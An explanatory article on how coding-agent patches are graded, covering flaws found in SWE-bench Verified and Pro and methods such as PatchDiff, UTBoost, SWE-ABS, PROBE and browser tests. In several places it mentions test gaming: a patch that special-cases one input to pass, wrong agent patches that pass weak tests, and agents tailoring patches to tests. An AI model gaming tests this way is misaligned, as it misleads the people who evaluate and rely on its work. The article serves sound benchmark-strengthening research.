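# Grading repository changes without tests from the original fix

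## Why the tests from an original fix can misgrade a repository change

A coding agent is a language model with tools to read and edit a software project's files and run commands there. A repository task gives the agent a request (a bug report, a feature or a refactoring) and the project's code repository as it was before anyone did the work. The agent submits a patch, which is a set of file changes. People who build, buy or train these agents need a grader, which is any procedure that turns a patch into a verdict or a score.

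The usual grader takes its tests from the project's history, where a person has already resolved the same request in a pull request, a proposed change that the project's maintainers review before merging it into the code. That person's change is the original fix, or gold patch. The pull request often also contained unit tests, short programs that call one piece of the code and compare the result with an expected value. A grader can run these issue-derived tests repeatedly on any other patch for the same request, without a human reader.

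In *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) turned this idea into a benchmark whose construction many later ones copied. They collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub and kept the merged ones that resolved an issue (a bug report or feature request) and changed the project's test files. Then they ran each pull request's tests twice, before and after applying the rest of its changes. Fail-to-pass tests fail before the original fix and pass after it. Pass-to-pass tests pass both times and check that what already worked still does. They kept only tasks with at least one fail-to-pass test, which left 2,294.

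### From issue text to verdict

The procedure works well on a task from SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics, which OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives as an example of a sound task. A user had reported that the function `kernS`, which turns text into a mathematical expression, crashes on the input `(2*x)/(x-1)` because the code reads the variable `kern` before assigning it a value. The agent receives this report and the repository as it stood at the time, but not the tests. It repairs the function and submits a patch.

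The grader applies the patch to a fresh copy of the repository and runs the fail-to-pass test. The original pull request had added a single assertion to this test, that `kernS("(2*x)/(x-1)")` must equal `2*x/(x-1)`, which crashes on the old code and passes on repaired code. The grader also runs the pass-to-pass tests. Jimenez and colleagues count a median of 51 of these additional tests per task across SWE-bench. The task counts as resolved only if every test passes, and there is no partial credit.

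That assertion doesn't depend on how the agent repaired the function, so any correct patch will pass it. But a patch that just recognised this one string and returned the expected expression would also pass, even though `kernS` would still crash on other inputs.

A grader can therefore make two kinds of error. It can pass a patch that is wrong or incomplete (a false accept), or fail a patch that does what the task asked (a false reject). *SWE-ABS* (2026), which presents a method for strengthening benchmark tests, describes the developers' tests as necessary but insufficient, because a correct patch must pass them but passing does not prove correctness. There is good evidence that incorrect patches can pass. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a manual analysis of 251 patches from one early agent, in which 12.75% were incorrect and still passed, and a later study of three systems, in which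 an average of 7.8% of the passing patches were incorrect. OpenAI's audits have cast doubt on the claim that a correct patch must pass.

False rejects are harder to prove than false accepts. Aggarwal and Hu (2026) point out in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* that one wrong patch that passes is enough to show that a test is weak, but a failing patch alone doesn't show that the test is at fault, because the patch may be wrong. Someone has to compare the patch with the request, which is written in ordinary and often imprecise language.

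### Tests that demand more than the request

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks from which human reviewers had tried to remove unfair tests and vague descriptions. By early 2026, progress on it had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published in February, examines whether the models or the tasks were responsible for the remaining failures. The company ran its model o3 on the tasks 64 times and selected the 138 that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six experienced software engineers independently reviewed each of these, and another team checked every fault they flagged.

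They found material defects in the tests or description of 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests were too narrow because they enforced particular implementation details. In 18.8%, the tests were too wide because they checked functionality the description didn't mention. Another 5.1% had various other defects.

The task pylint-4551 has a test that is too narrow. Pylint checks Python code and includes a program, pyreverse, that draws diagrams of a project's classes. A user complained that pyreverse ignored type hints, the annotations with which a programmer declares that a variable holds, say, a string, and asked for output like `a : String`. The original fix added a helper function named `get_annotation`, and the test file imports it by that name, which appears nowhere in the issue. An agent may put the same logic inside an existing function, or choose another name, and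 still produce the diagram the user wanted. Python then stops with an import error before running any test in the file, and the patch fails without its output being checked.

The tests for sympy-18199 check more than the task description asks for. The function `nthroot_mod` looks for whole numbers x for which xⁿ and a given number a leave the same remainder when divided by p. The issue in the task description reports that the function omits the solution x = 0 when a is divisible by p. For example, it should return 0 for a = 17 × 17, n = 5 and p = 17. The pull request that fixed this bug also closed two other issues, and according to its description, `nthroot_mod` now supports composite (non-prime) values of p. The benchmark's task description leaves out those two issues, but the tests cover all three. OpenAI observed models that correctly fixed the described issue but failed the tests for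 the other two.

### How common the defects are

The audit's 59.4% is the share of flawed tasks among 138 that o3, a strong model, had trouble with, which comes to about 82 tasks. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark*, a news report on the audit, wrongly gave it as the share of the whole benchmark. If the engineers judged correctly, at least 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or 16.4%, are defective, but the audit does not establish the condition of the other 362. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) make the same objection in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, arguing that a sample chosen by failure can reveal what goes wrong, but that an estimate for the complete benchmark would need a representative sample. The selection also overrepresents false rejects, because o3 would probably have consistently solved any task whose tests accept almost anything, and the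 engineers would then never have reviewed it.

Two later studies covered all 500 tasks. Wang, Xu and He (2026), in *PAIChecker*, read every task by hand and found a mismatch between the pull request and the issue in 68 of them, or 13.6%. In twelve of these, as in sympy-18199, the pull request resolved several issues but the task described only one. Their method mostly compares what people wrote in the issue and in the pull request, so it is poorly suited to catching a test that checks for some small detail. They put only one task in the category for exact wording that the issue lacks.

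Aggarwal and Hu gave two language models from different companies the issue text and the tests, without the repository or the original fix, and asked whether every correct fix by a competent developer who had not seen the tests would pass. For 117 tasks, or 23%, both models answered that some reasonable fix would fail. In django-16667, for example, a date widget in the web framework Django crashes when someone submits an enormous year. The test requires the repaired widget to return exactly `0-0-0`, although the issue doesn't specify a return value and the widget already returns other invalid dates as submitted. On tasks already labeled as overspecified or sound, the pair of models flagged 89% of the overspecified ones and 4% of the sound ones. Those tasks were clear cases, and nobody has measured how the models do on borderline ones.

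In both studies, defects are more common among the hard tasks. Wang and colleagues found a mismatch in 41.2% of the 34 tasks that none of 131 agents had solved, against 5.7% of the tasks that more than 100 agents had solved. Aggarwal and Hu flagged 85% of the tasks that none of the top 30 submissions solved, against 5% of those that at least 90% of the submissions solved. The studies count different things, so their figures should not be averaged, but in both, the rate for the whole set is well below 59%.

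Aggarwal and Hu also checked their flags by having a language model loosen the disputed requirements in the flagged tests, then rerunning the tests on 2,186 patches that had failed them but had failed no pass-to-pass test. Of these, 61% now passed. Some of that increase comes from the tests being weaker, since 29% of patches passed after forced loosening on tasks that neither model had flagged. If every newly passing patch counted as correct, each of the top 30 submissions would gain between 33 and 60 tasks, and 28 of the 30 would change rank. Aggarwal and Hu call these gains an upper bound.

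Overly strict tests may also favour an agent that has seen the answer. OpenAI judged 31 tasks almost impossible to solve from their descriptions, and GPT-5.2 solved them. One of them, django-14725, requires a parameter named `edit_only`, which the issue does not explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled the parameter from a later Django release, which it knew from training on public code.

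OpenAI responded to the February audit by recommending SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with 731 public tasks. According to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, its makers had tried to prevent the problem by having human experts add a list of requirements to each task and, in some cases, a description of the interface. In July 2026 OpenAI published an audit of this benchmark too, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter checked the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. Those tasks then went through two reviews. In one, investigating agents ran tests and inspected the repository several times, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark). In the other, five experienced engineers looked at each task, and 249 were judged broken (34.1%). OpenAI summarised the two results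 as about 30% and withdrew its recommendation.

These percentages, unlike the 59.4%, do refer to the full set, because the filter had covered all 731 tasks. They still depend on the filter, since neither review opened the 445 tasks that it let through. OpenAI sorted the defects into four types:

- Overly strict tests enforce details of implementation that the prompt does not specify. These are the narrow tests of the February audit, and they cause false rejects.
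- Underspecified prompts omit requirements that the hidden tests enforce and that a solver could not reasonably infer. The February audit classed these as wide tests. They also cause false rejects.
- Low-coverage tests check too little of the requested feature, so that incomplete patches pass. These are false accepts.
- Misleading prompts point towards the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests, and a patch that follows the instructions fails.

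The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a misleading prompt from the book catalogue OpenLibrary, where the description specified one space but the hidden test required two. Verified also contains contradictions. In pylint-4661, the reporter asks for Pylint's data to move to `~/.local/share`, but the test requires the cache directory. None of the top 30 submissions solved that task.

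The engineers and the agents differed most over low-coverage tests, which the engineers chose as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1%. False accepts seem easier to overlook than false rejects, perhaps because nobody has a reason to investigate a passing patch.

### Where the defects come from

Most of these tests were adequate for their original purpose. The developer who writes a fix usually writes its tests at the same time, knows what the new function is called, and has no reason to avoid using that name in the tests. As OpenAI explains in the Pro audit, the tests in a pull request validate one specific change. They were not written to define the task for someone who might solve it another way.

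Much of what defines a correct change is in the discussion around it, which the benchmark leaves out. For example, a user of the machine-learning library scikit-learn noticed that a function ignored its `copy` parameter and asked whether he was missing something. In the pull request, the developers agreed to retire the parameter with a warning and settled on the warning's wording. The test in the resulting task, scikit-learn-14520 in the original SWE-bench, passes only if the warning matches word for word, but an agent sees only the user's question. Among the 68 mismatched tasks in SWE-bench Verified, Wang and colleagues count 12 in which the reporter supplied necessary details later in the discussion and 6 in which the discussion moved on to a new problem.

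The original fix can be faulty. Wang and colleagues found 14 tasks in which it introduced new bugs and 16 in which it was incomplete and needed a follow-up. Tests from such a fix may record the faulty behaviour as the expected result, or check only the part the developer had finished.

Weak tests have a similar origin. Inside a project, a thin test does little harm because a maintainer also reads the code and can refuse a patch that passes. The benchmark grades by the tests alone, without that review. Selecting tests that go from failing to passing does not make up for the loss. Such a test distinguishes the old code from the fixed code but, as Wu and colleagues note, may contain only one example of what the requirement covers. The transition does not show how well the test would grade the many other patches, right and wrong, that an agent could write.

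### Other graders

Some requests never had their own tests, and existing tests may have any of these defects. The alternative methods judge a change against something other than those tests, though several still run code.

| Grader | What it needs | What it observes |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthened tests | Issue-derived tests to start from, and engineers or a test generator to correct and extend them | Behaviour of the patched code on more cases than the pull request covered |
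| End-to-end tests | An application that runs, and scripts that drive it as a user would, often through a browser | What the running application does in response to a user |
| A project's own test suite | A project with a broad suite, and an environment in which it runs | Behaviour across the features that the suite covers |
| Rubric with a judge | A list of written criteria, usually with weights, and a language model (the judge) to mark the patch against them | The patch itself, with any files or logs that the judge may read |
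| Maintainer review | Time from a person who decides what a project merges | Correctness, code quality and fit with the project, in that person's opinion |
| Static analysis | A program that examines code without running it, and a set of rules | Patterns in the source that suggest security flaws or costly upkeep |
| Pairwise human preference | People who compare the work of two assistants on the same request | Which of the two they prefer |
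| Payout-weighted score | The sum that somebody once paid for each task, and another grader to decide pass or fail | The money attached to the tasks that the agent solved |

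## Strengthening existing tests with experts and test generators

The makers of a benchmark can often repair a weak test instead of changing to another kind of grader. The `kernS` test, which accepts a patch that recognises only one input, is a simple case. The repair takes four steps:

1. Find behaviour that the tests do not constrain. For `kernS`, this is the result for every other input.
2. Write tests for that behaviour, such as calls to `kernS` with several other expressions.
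3. Run the new tests on the original fix and on correct patches that solve the task in a different way. If one of these fails, the new tests are too strict.
4. Run them on wrong patches, such as the one that recognises a single string. If one of these passes, the tests are still too weak.

An over-strict test needs a different repair. For pylint-4551, whose test depends on the name of a helper function, someone could rewrite the test to check only the resulting diagram, or add the function's name to the request. Either way, the original fix must still pass.

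### Screening and rewriting by people

To create SWE-bench Verified, reviewers screened 1,699 randomly chosen SWE-bench tasks and rated the severity of each problem on a scale, according to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI Releases SWE-bench Verified*. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that 93 software developers took part and that three of them reviewed each task separately. OpenAI released the 500 tasks that its reviewers judged unproblematic.

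Screening can remove a task with an unfair test or a vague description, but it doesn't change the tests of the remaining tasks. It also depends on what reviewers notice, and they can see an unfair requirement in the test file but have to imagine a missing test. Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *UTBoost*, argue that even experienced engineers struggle to tell whether the tests for an issue are comprehensive, and they found insufficient tests in 26 of the 500 approved tasks. Epoch AI, citing the three reviews per task, estimated that only 5% to 10% of Verified was flawed, but OpenAI's later audit implies a higher share.

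Removing tasks also changes what a score means. GPT-4o resolved 16% of the original benchmark and 33.2% of Verified. Weights & Biases takes this as a sign that the original may have underestimated models, but the two percentages come from different sets of tasks.

For SWE-bench Pro, experts instead expanded the requests. Adding a description of the interface would make the pylint test fair without changing it, because the agent would know what to name its helper. This keeps a task that screening would have discarded. But it also gives the agent part of the design that the original developer had to work out, and the added text can be wrong, as with the spacing in the OpenLibrary task.

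Better instructions don't strengthen weak tests. *SWE-ABS* points out that Pro's tests still come from pull requests. The paper's test generator produced stricter tests for 97 of 150 sampled Pro tasks (64.7%), meaning that at least one patch that had passed the original tests failed the new ones. For Verified, the share was 50.2%, but the Pro sample contains only tasks that some agent had already passed, which inflates its rate.

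### Comparing a patch with the original fix

One way to find what the tests miss is to look for inputs that make a passing patch and the original fix behave differently. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) did this for 877 passing patches from three agents on SWE-bench Verified.

They began with tests that already existed. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the pull request changed, so they ran the project's other test files too. This exposed 68 wrong patches, the source of the 7.8% average that *What's in a Benchmark?* cites. Then they applied PatchDiff, a tool they had built to generate tests that distinguish two patches:

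1. PatchDiff traces which functions the developers' tests call on the way to the changed code. It selects up to ten functions that the tests call directly.
2. For each one, it gives a language model both patches and the surrounding code, and asks for tests that pass with one patch and fail with the other.
3. It runs each test 20 times on both versions. It keeps a test only if one version passes every time and the other fails at least once.

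In sympy-22714, creating a geometric point with automatic evaluation switched off caused an error about imaginary coordinates, even though the coordinates were real. One agent's patch skipped the check for imaginary coordinates whenever evaluation was off. PatchDiff generated a test that creates a point with an imaginary coordinate. The original fix correctly rejects the point, but the agent's patch accepts it.

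PatchDiff found a difference in behaviour for 29.6% of the passing patches. Wang, Pradel and Liu examined 77 of these patches by hand. They judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, and could not decide on the other 51 because the issues lacked enough detail. In matplotlib-25311, for instance, a user could not save a figure with pickle, Python's tool for storing objects. The agent's patch leaves the figure's canvas empty after loading, while the original fix keeps it accessible. Both stop the reported error, and the issue does not specify whether the canvas should still be there.

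From this sample, they estimated that 11.0% of all passing patches were wrong, which inflated the agents' scores by about six percentage points. A grader that rejected every patch with a difference would lower the scores by 17.3 points on average. The differences help decide which patches a person should examine, but most do not prove a mistake.

### Generating tests and reviewing the disagreements

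UTBoost keeps the comparison with the original fix but aims to produce tests that a benchmark can reuse. Its generator gives GPT-4o the issue, the original tests and an outline of the repository. The model narrows down where new tests belong, first to a few files, then to functions or classes, and finally to lines. It then writes many alternative sets of tests. UTBoost uses the original fix only after the tests are written, when it runs them on the fix and on each agent's passing patch. If the results differ, two of the researchers read the tests and patches and decide whether the original tests were inadequate.

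One of the weak tests belonged to seaborn-3010, which concerns a curve-fitting function in a Python plotting library. The function takes pairs of x and y values and was supposed to handle missing data. The original test has missing values in both x and y. UTBoost added a case in which only x has one. An IBM agent's patch removed missing values from x and y separately, so in the new case the two lists had different lengths and the function raised an error.

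Yu and colleagues found 36 tasks with insufficient tests. Of these, 23 are in SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset of SWE-bench, and 26 are in SWE-bench Verified, with some in both. On the 23 Lite tasks, 170 of the 599 patches that had passed were wrong (28.4%). On the 26 Verified tasks, 92 of 584 were wrong (15.7%). These percentages cover only the tasks with insufficient tests, not all passing patches in each benchmark.

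The researchers also found that the program SWE-bench uses to extract test results from logs misread entries that spanned two lines. In django-13710, it recorded "Regression for #9362" as the name of a test. A corrected program changed the recorded tests for more than half of the tasks in both sets. It exposed 64 wrong patches in Lite and 79 in Verified, where the new tests had found slightly more.

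Together, the two repairs exposed 176 wrong patches in Lite and 169 in Verified. They changed the rank of 18 of 44 agents on Lite and 11 of 45 on Verified. Amazon's agent had led Verified with 55.0% to devlo's 54.2%, but after the repairs both had 53.6%. Yu and colleagues do not separate the new tests' effect on the rankings from the corrected program's.

Generating UTBoost's tests cost $1.60 per task in model fees, not counting the researchers' time. But UTBoost needs a passing patch to compare with the original fix, so it cannot examine a task that no agent has solved. Later methods avoid this limit by making their own wrong patches.

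### Finding untested code and then attacking the tests

*SWE-ABS* describes a method with two stages. In the first, GPT-5 receives the issue, the original fix and its tests, and writes a broader set of tests. It then revises any that depend too closely on the fix. To find what these tests still miss, the method uses program slicing, which follows the flow of data and control through a program. It traces backwards from the lines the fix changed to code that affects them, and forwards to code they affect. A coverage tool records which of these lines the tests execute, and the model writes more tests for the lines they don't. The search stays within the function or class the fix changed, because analysing the whole program would take too much computation.

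A test can execute a line without checking everything that the line must do. In django-10973, the original fix converts a database password to text before passing it to another program through an environment variable, which must contain text. The developers' test uses the password `secret`, which is already text, so it passes with or without the conversion. Twenty-five agent patches without the conversion passed.

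The second stage looks for gaps of this kind by attacking the tests:

1. A language model writes up to two variants of the original fix for each task. Each should contain a subtle error but pass the original tests.
2. Three language-model judgements, decided by majority vote, establish whether a variant concerns the issue and whether it really behaves differently from the fix.
3. If a variant behaves differently but passes the tests from the first stage, the model writes a test that rejects it.
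4. If a variant turns out to behave the same but fails, the model loosens the tests responsible.

The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of the 11,041 patches from the top 30 agents on SWE-bench Verified that had passed the original tests. The rejected patches spanned 251 of the 500 tasks. Scores fell by an average of 14.56 percentage points. The leading agent dropped from 78.8% to 62.2% and from first place to fifth. All 30 agents changed position, and one rose from 20th to 11th.

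Most of the effect came from asking the model for more tests. These initial tests rejected at least one patch on 190 tasks. Adding tests for the code found by slicing raised the number of tasks to 198, and the wrong variants raised it to 251. The complete process cost an average of $2.50 and took 18.5 minutes per task.

### Using wrong variants to direct the new tests

*Probe to Generate* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents PROBE, a method that starts with the wrong variants and writes tests only for the gaps they reveal. It works as follows on a simplified version of django-11276.

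Django's `escape()` function converts characters that have a special meaning in HTML into codes. `urlize()` turns web addresses in a text into links and has to convert those codes back before it processes an address. The issue is a request to change the format of the codes. The original fix updates both functions, but a patch from an agent named Trae updates only `escape()`, so `urlize()` is still written for the old format. The developers' test checks only the output of `escape()`, so Trae's patch passes.

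1. PROBE makes a variant of the original fix with an error in its change to `urlize()`.
2. It runs the existing tests on this variant. They all pass, which shows that none of them constrains the new behaviour of `urlize()`.
3. It gives a language model the original fix and the faulty variant, and asks for tests that distinguish them. The resulting test passes a text through both functions and checks the address at the end.
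4. It keeps the test because the original fix passes and the variant fails. Trae's patch fails as well, although no agent's patch played any part in creating the test.

PROBE makes variants only in code that the original fix changed. It could find this gap because the fix had also changed `urlize()`. It does not target damage that a patch does to functions the fix left unchanged.

Li and colleagues applied PROBE to all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Some variants came from 32 mechanical edits, such as replacing `>` with `>=` or making a condition always false, and GPT-5-mini wrote the others. On 385 tasks (77%), at least one variant passed all the existing tests. The mechanical edits alone produced such a variant on only 50. In a sample of 77 affected tasks, the most common weakness was that the tests tried too few inputs (43 cases).

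The 77% probably overstates the share of tasks with a serious gap. PROBE produced usable tests for 211 tasks. For the other 174, no accepted test separates the variant from the original fix, and the only evidence that the two differ comes from filters, including a language model. Even on the 211 tasks, the new tests raised the share of lines executed in and around the fix only from 40.8% to 51.6%.

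The new tests rejected 329 passing patches from ten leading agents and lowered their scores by 4.2 to 9.0 points. The two agents in joint first place stayed there, but Atlassian's fell from joint fifth to eighth, and Warp's rose from eighth to joint fifth. Two repetitions of the process rejected 353 and 312 patches, so the overall effect does not depend on a single run of the language model.

Li and colleagues also ran UTBoost with GPT-5-mini on the same agents' patches. It rejected 129 of them, and PROBE had rejected only 14 of those. If most of the two methods' rejections are correct, each method misses most of the errors that the other finds, and a benchmark strengthened by only one of them will still accept many wrong patches.

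### Can the new tests reject valid alternatives?

All these methods treat the original fix as correct. When a request allows several behaviours, a test generated from the fix may turn the developer's choice into a requirement. This happened with pytest-7205, a crash in the testing tool pytest when it displayed certain values. The original fix displays them safely and happens to shorten them to 42 characters. A test from SWE-ABS required the output to be at most 42 characters, although the issue set no limit. The test would have rejected a correct patch that produced longer output.

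The methods use different safeguards against this:

| Method | Safeguard | Result of the researchers' checks |
|---|---|---|
| PatchDiff | It keeps only tests that go through functions the developers' own tests call directly. People judge the differences. | Of 77 differing patches, 22 wrong, 4 correct and 51 undecided |
| UTBoost | Two researchers review each disagreement with the original fix. | 36 tasks with insufficient tests |
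| SWE-ABS | A model revises tests that depend on details of the fix and loosens those that reject equivalent variants. | Over-strict tests on 53 of 500 tasks, which the researchers corrected by hand |
| PROBE | Tests may use only public functions, must accept rewritten versions of the fix, and must pass a language model's screening. | No valid patch among 66 rejected ones, though the paper elsewhere mentions one ambiguous rejection |

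*SWE-ABS* reports 251 strengthened tasks and 2,184 rejected patches. Without the 53 tasks whose generated tests needed manual correction, these figures fall to 206 and 1,683. Those tasks therefore account for 45 of the strengthened tasks and 23% of the rejections. The published results describe the corrected tests, so running the generator without manually reading and correcting its tests will likely produce more false rejects.

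PROBE checks its tests by rewriting the original fix without changing its behaviour, for example by renaming variables or replacing one kind of loop with another. A sound test should still pass. This check and the language model's screening together removed 23% of the candidate tests. The rewriting can catch a test that depends on a variable's name, but it could not catch one that requires the 42-character limit, because every rewritten version would also shorten the output to 42 characters. The equivalent variants in SWE-ABS have the same weakness. Step 3 of the repair needs correct patches that behave differently from the original fix wherever the request permits it, so that it can detect arbitrary choices. Agents can supply some of these patches, but someone must first judge them against the request.

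The studies differ most on that judgement. Li and colleagues considered nearly all the rejections they examined justified, while Wang, Pradel and Liu were undecided about two thirds of their sample. Some of the gap must come from the tests, since PatchDiff looks for any difference and PROBE tries to test only the behaviour intended in the issue. The reviewers also chose from different answers. Li and colleagues asked whether a rejection reflected a real defect or an over-strict test, while Wang, Pradel and Liu also allowed the answer that the request did not contain enough information to decide. In both studies, the reviewers had also built the tool.

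The password task shows why the third answer is useful. *SWE-ABS* counts the 25 patches that don't convert the password to text as wrong, but its summary of the request, to pass the password through an environment variable, does not mention passwords that are numbers. Whether a correct patch must handle them depends on how much care a developer should take beyond the request, which more tests cannot determine.

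All four studies also re-examined only patches that had passed the original tests, so scores could fall but never rise. Correct patches that an over-strict original test had rejected stayed rejected. Accepting them would require loosening the test, completing the request, or having a language model adapt the test to each patch. The generators also need an original fix to determine the correct output, so they cannot write tests for a request that nobody has resolved yet.

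## Writing end-to-end and browser tests

Unit tests call the functions inside a patch, which is why the pylint test failed any agent that chose another name for its helper. An end-to-end test runs the whole application and uses it as a person would, so function names don't affect the verdict. Its author can also write it from the request alone, although a known correct patch is still useful for checking the test.

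For a web application, grading a patch takes four steps:

1. The grader applies the patch to a fresh copy of the repository and builds the application, turning the source code into files that a browser can load. If the build fails, so does the patch.
2. It starts the services that the application needs, such as a web server and a database, and fills the database with known records.
3. It opens a browser and goes through a user's actions in order, such as opening a page, filling in a field and pressing a button.
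4. It compares what appears on the page with the expected result.

A script usually controls the browser through a tool such as Playwright, a library for finding elements on a page, clicking, typing and reading text. The script identifies each element by a selector, which may be its visible label, its class name in the page's code or its position. A correct patch can fail a test if it changes what the selector relies on.

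### A browser test for an invented bug

Suppose a user of a small expense tracker reports: "If I leave the amount empty and press Save, a blank expense appears in my list. It shouldn't be possible to save an expense without an amount." The developer makes the form stay open and show the message "Enter an amount", then writes this test:

```ts
test('an expense needs an amount', async ({ page }) => {
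  await page.goto('http://localhost:8080/expenses/new');
  await page.getByLabel('Description').fill('Taxi');
  await page.getByRole('button', { name: 'Save' }).click();
  await expect(page.getByText('Enter an amount')).toBeVisible();
});
```

The old code shows no message, so the test fails before the fix and passes after it.

An agent might instead disable the Save button until the user has typed an amount. This does what the user asked, but Playwright waits for a button to become enabled before clicking it. The button stays disabled, so the click times out and the test fails, which is a false reject.

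Another agent's patch might show the message but send the expense to the server anyway. The test would pass, which is a false accept, because the user would find a blank expense in the list the next time they opened it.

Both errors occur because the test checks the developer's message instead of the list that the user complained about. A better test tries to save the expense and then looks at the list:

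```ts
test('an expense without an amount is not saved', async ({ page }) => {
  await page.goto('http://localhost:8080/expenses/new');
  await page.getByLabel('Description').fill('Taxi');
  const save = page.getByRole('button', { name: 'Save' });
  if (await save.isEnabled()) await save.click();
  await page.goto('http://localhost:8080/expenses');
  await expect(page.getByText('Lunch')).toBeVisible();
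  await expect(page.getByText('Taxi')).toHaveCount(0);
});
```

The grader added the "Lunch" expense to the database beforehand. Without the "Lunch" line, the final check could pass just because the list hadn't loaded yet. This test accepts a patch that disables the button and rejects the patch that saves the expense anyway.

The test would also accept a patch that stopped the form from saving anything, so the grader needs another test that saves an expense with an amount, which serves as a pass-to-pass test. The unrepaired application may also pass the first test if the script leaves the form before the browser has sent the expense.

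### SWE-Lancer

*Introducing the SWE-Lancer benchmark* (Miserendino, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI benchmark from February 2025 with more than 1,400 tasks from the freelance marketplace Upwork and real payouts totalling $1 million. In the coding tasks, an agent fixes a bug or adds a feature, and end-to-end tests grade the patch. Experienced software engineers verified these tests three times.

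Inspect Evals' *SWE-Lancer* documents a version of the benchmark that anyone can run. All 463 tasks come from the open-source code of Expensify, an app for managing expenses, and 198 are coding tasks. To grade a patch, the program recompiles the application, starts a server and runs the Playwright tests.

The agent can try the application before it submits, using a function called the user tool. The tool runs the same steps as the grader but handles output and logs differently, so the agent can discover that its patch breaks the build or that a page no longer loads. Because the tool is so similar to the grader, it also makes it easier for the agent to tailor a patch to the tests.

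Inspect Evals gives approximate times on an Apple Silicon computer:

| Step | Separate image for each task | One image for all tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Download the image | 40 seconds per task | 40 seconds once |
| Start the container | 40 seconds | 200 seconds |
| Compile the application | Already done | 60 to 90 seconds |
| Full `npm test` run | 9 minutes | 9 minutes |
| User tool | 3 to 4 minutes | 3 to 4 minutes |

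An image here is a prepared copy of the software environment, and `npm test` runs the project's full test suite. If grading an attempt takes as long as running the user tool, grading one attempt at each of 195 coding tasks takes about 10 to 13 hours of machine time. Several machines can share the work, but a test that calls one Python function takes far less machine time.

The figure is 195 because Inspect Evals has excluded three of the 198 coding tasks as faulty, so triple verification evidently missed some problems. Inspect Evals doesn't describe the faults. The share of defective tasks may be higher than 1.5%, since it doesn't report reviewing the others. In its own trial, GPT-4o solved 1 of 19 coding tasks, compared with 8.0% of the full set in the original results. That trial is too small to show whether the two versions give similar results.

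When a browser test fails, a reviewer may need to find out whether the patch or the test is at fault. Inspect Evals can save a video of the browser and a step-by-step trace, or let the reviewer watch the run live. The reviewer could then see, for example, that the script was waiting for a disabled button.

The other 265 tasks are managerial. The model chooses one of several proposals for solving a problem, and the grader compares its choice with the original engineering manager's. This method needs no build or browser, so it takes few resources. However, it tests whether a model can judge other people's plans and cannot be used to grade a patch.

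It also treats one manager's decision as the only correct answer. Two proposals might both work, and the manager may have chosen between them for a reason that isn't in the text. A model that guesses randomly among four proposals will also be right a quarter of the time. GPT-4o's 37.0% on the managerial tasks in the original results is therefore not directly comparable with its 8.0% on the coding tasks.

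### Flaky tests

A flaky test can both pass and fail on the same code. Browser tests are especially prone to this because their results depend on many things besides the patch, including network connections, machine speed and data left behind by earlier tests.

SWE-Lancer originally needed an internet connection to run. In July 2025 OpenAI released a revised dataset that works offline. According to Miserendino and colleagues, this removed "a primary source of variability in model performance", so comparing old scores with new ones could be misleading.

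*Vibe Code Bench* (Tran, Nashold et al., 2026), a benchmark in which models build complete web applications, is set up to avoid some of these problems. Applications that send email or take payments use test versions of those services, which run in isolated containers. Each test starts in a new browser session and uses its own accounts and data, so one test cannot affect another.

Leftover processes could also cause tests to fail correct patches. Inspect Evals warns that SWE-Lancer's coding tasks may not shut down all their processes, so memory use builds up over a run. If the machine runs short of memory, it may respond too slowly for a later test to pass.

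Timing often causes trouble in browser tests. A script that pauses for a fixed two seconds will fail when the page takes three, and waste time when it takes one. Expensify's *playwright app testing*, a set of instructions for coding agents that work on the app, recommends checking the state of the page after an action and adding a short wait only if it hasn't updated. Playwright's `expect` checks similarly repeat until the condition holds or the time limit passes.

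Even rare test failures can make a grader reject many correct patches. Suppose a grader requires a patch to pass 20 browser tests, and each has an independent 1% chance of failing a correct patch. The chance that all 20 pass is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, so the grader rejects about 18% of correct patches.

A grader can rerun failed tests to reduce accidental failures. If it allows three attempts and accepts any pass, a test with a 1% chance of failing by accident will fail all three only once in a million times. This holds only if the failures are independent, which they won't be if the machine is overloaded throughout.

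Reruns also make wrong patches that work only some of the time more likely to pass. A patch that passes in 30% of runs has a 66% chance of passing at least once in three runs (1 − 0.7³). A better approach is to find flaky tests before using them, by running each test repeatedly on a correct patch and on the unrepaired code. Twenty runs are not many for this purpose, because a test that fails 5% of the time has only a 64% chance of failing at least once.

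### Scripted tests for complete applications

The same method can grade an application that an agent builds from scratch. *Web-Bench* (Xu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) presents 50 web projects designed by engineers with 5 to 10 years of experience. Each project consists of 20 tasks that build on one another, with an average of 3.6 Playwright tests per task. If a patch fails, the agent sees the error and gets one more attempt. If that also fails, evaluation of the project ends.

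The stricter of the benchmark's two scores counts only the tasks that a model passes before its first failure, so a model that fails task 6 scores 5 out of 20, or 25%. If that failure was a false reject caused by a faulty test, the model loses credit for task 6 and for all the later tasks it might have solved. Xu and colleagues therefore calibrate each project by looking for vague descriptions, conflicts between a description and its tests, and tests that are too strict or too lenient.

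Test scripts find page elements by identifiers such as class names, so the request has to specify them. *EvoWeb* (Nukrai, Alon and colleagues, 2026) quotes a Web-Bench task in which the agent must create a component called `BlogList`, give its entries the class name `list-item` and make the component 300 pixels wide. Such details make the tests fairer, much as the added interface descriptions do in SWE-bench Pro, but few users would include them in a request.

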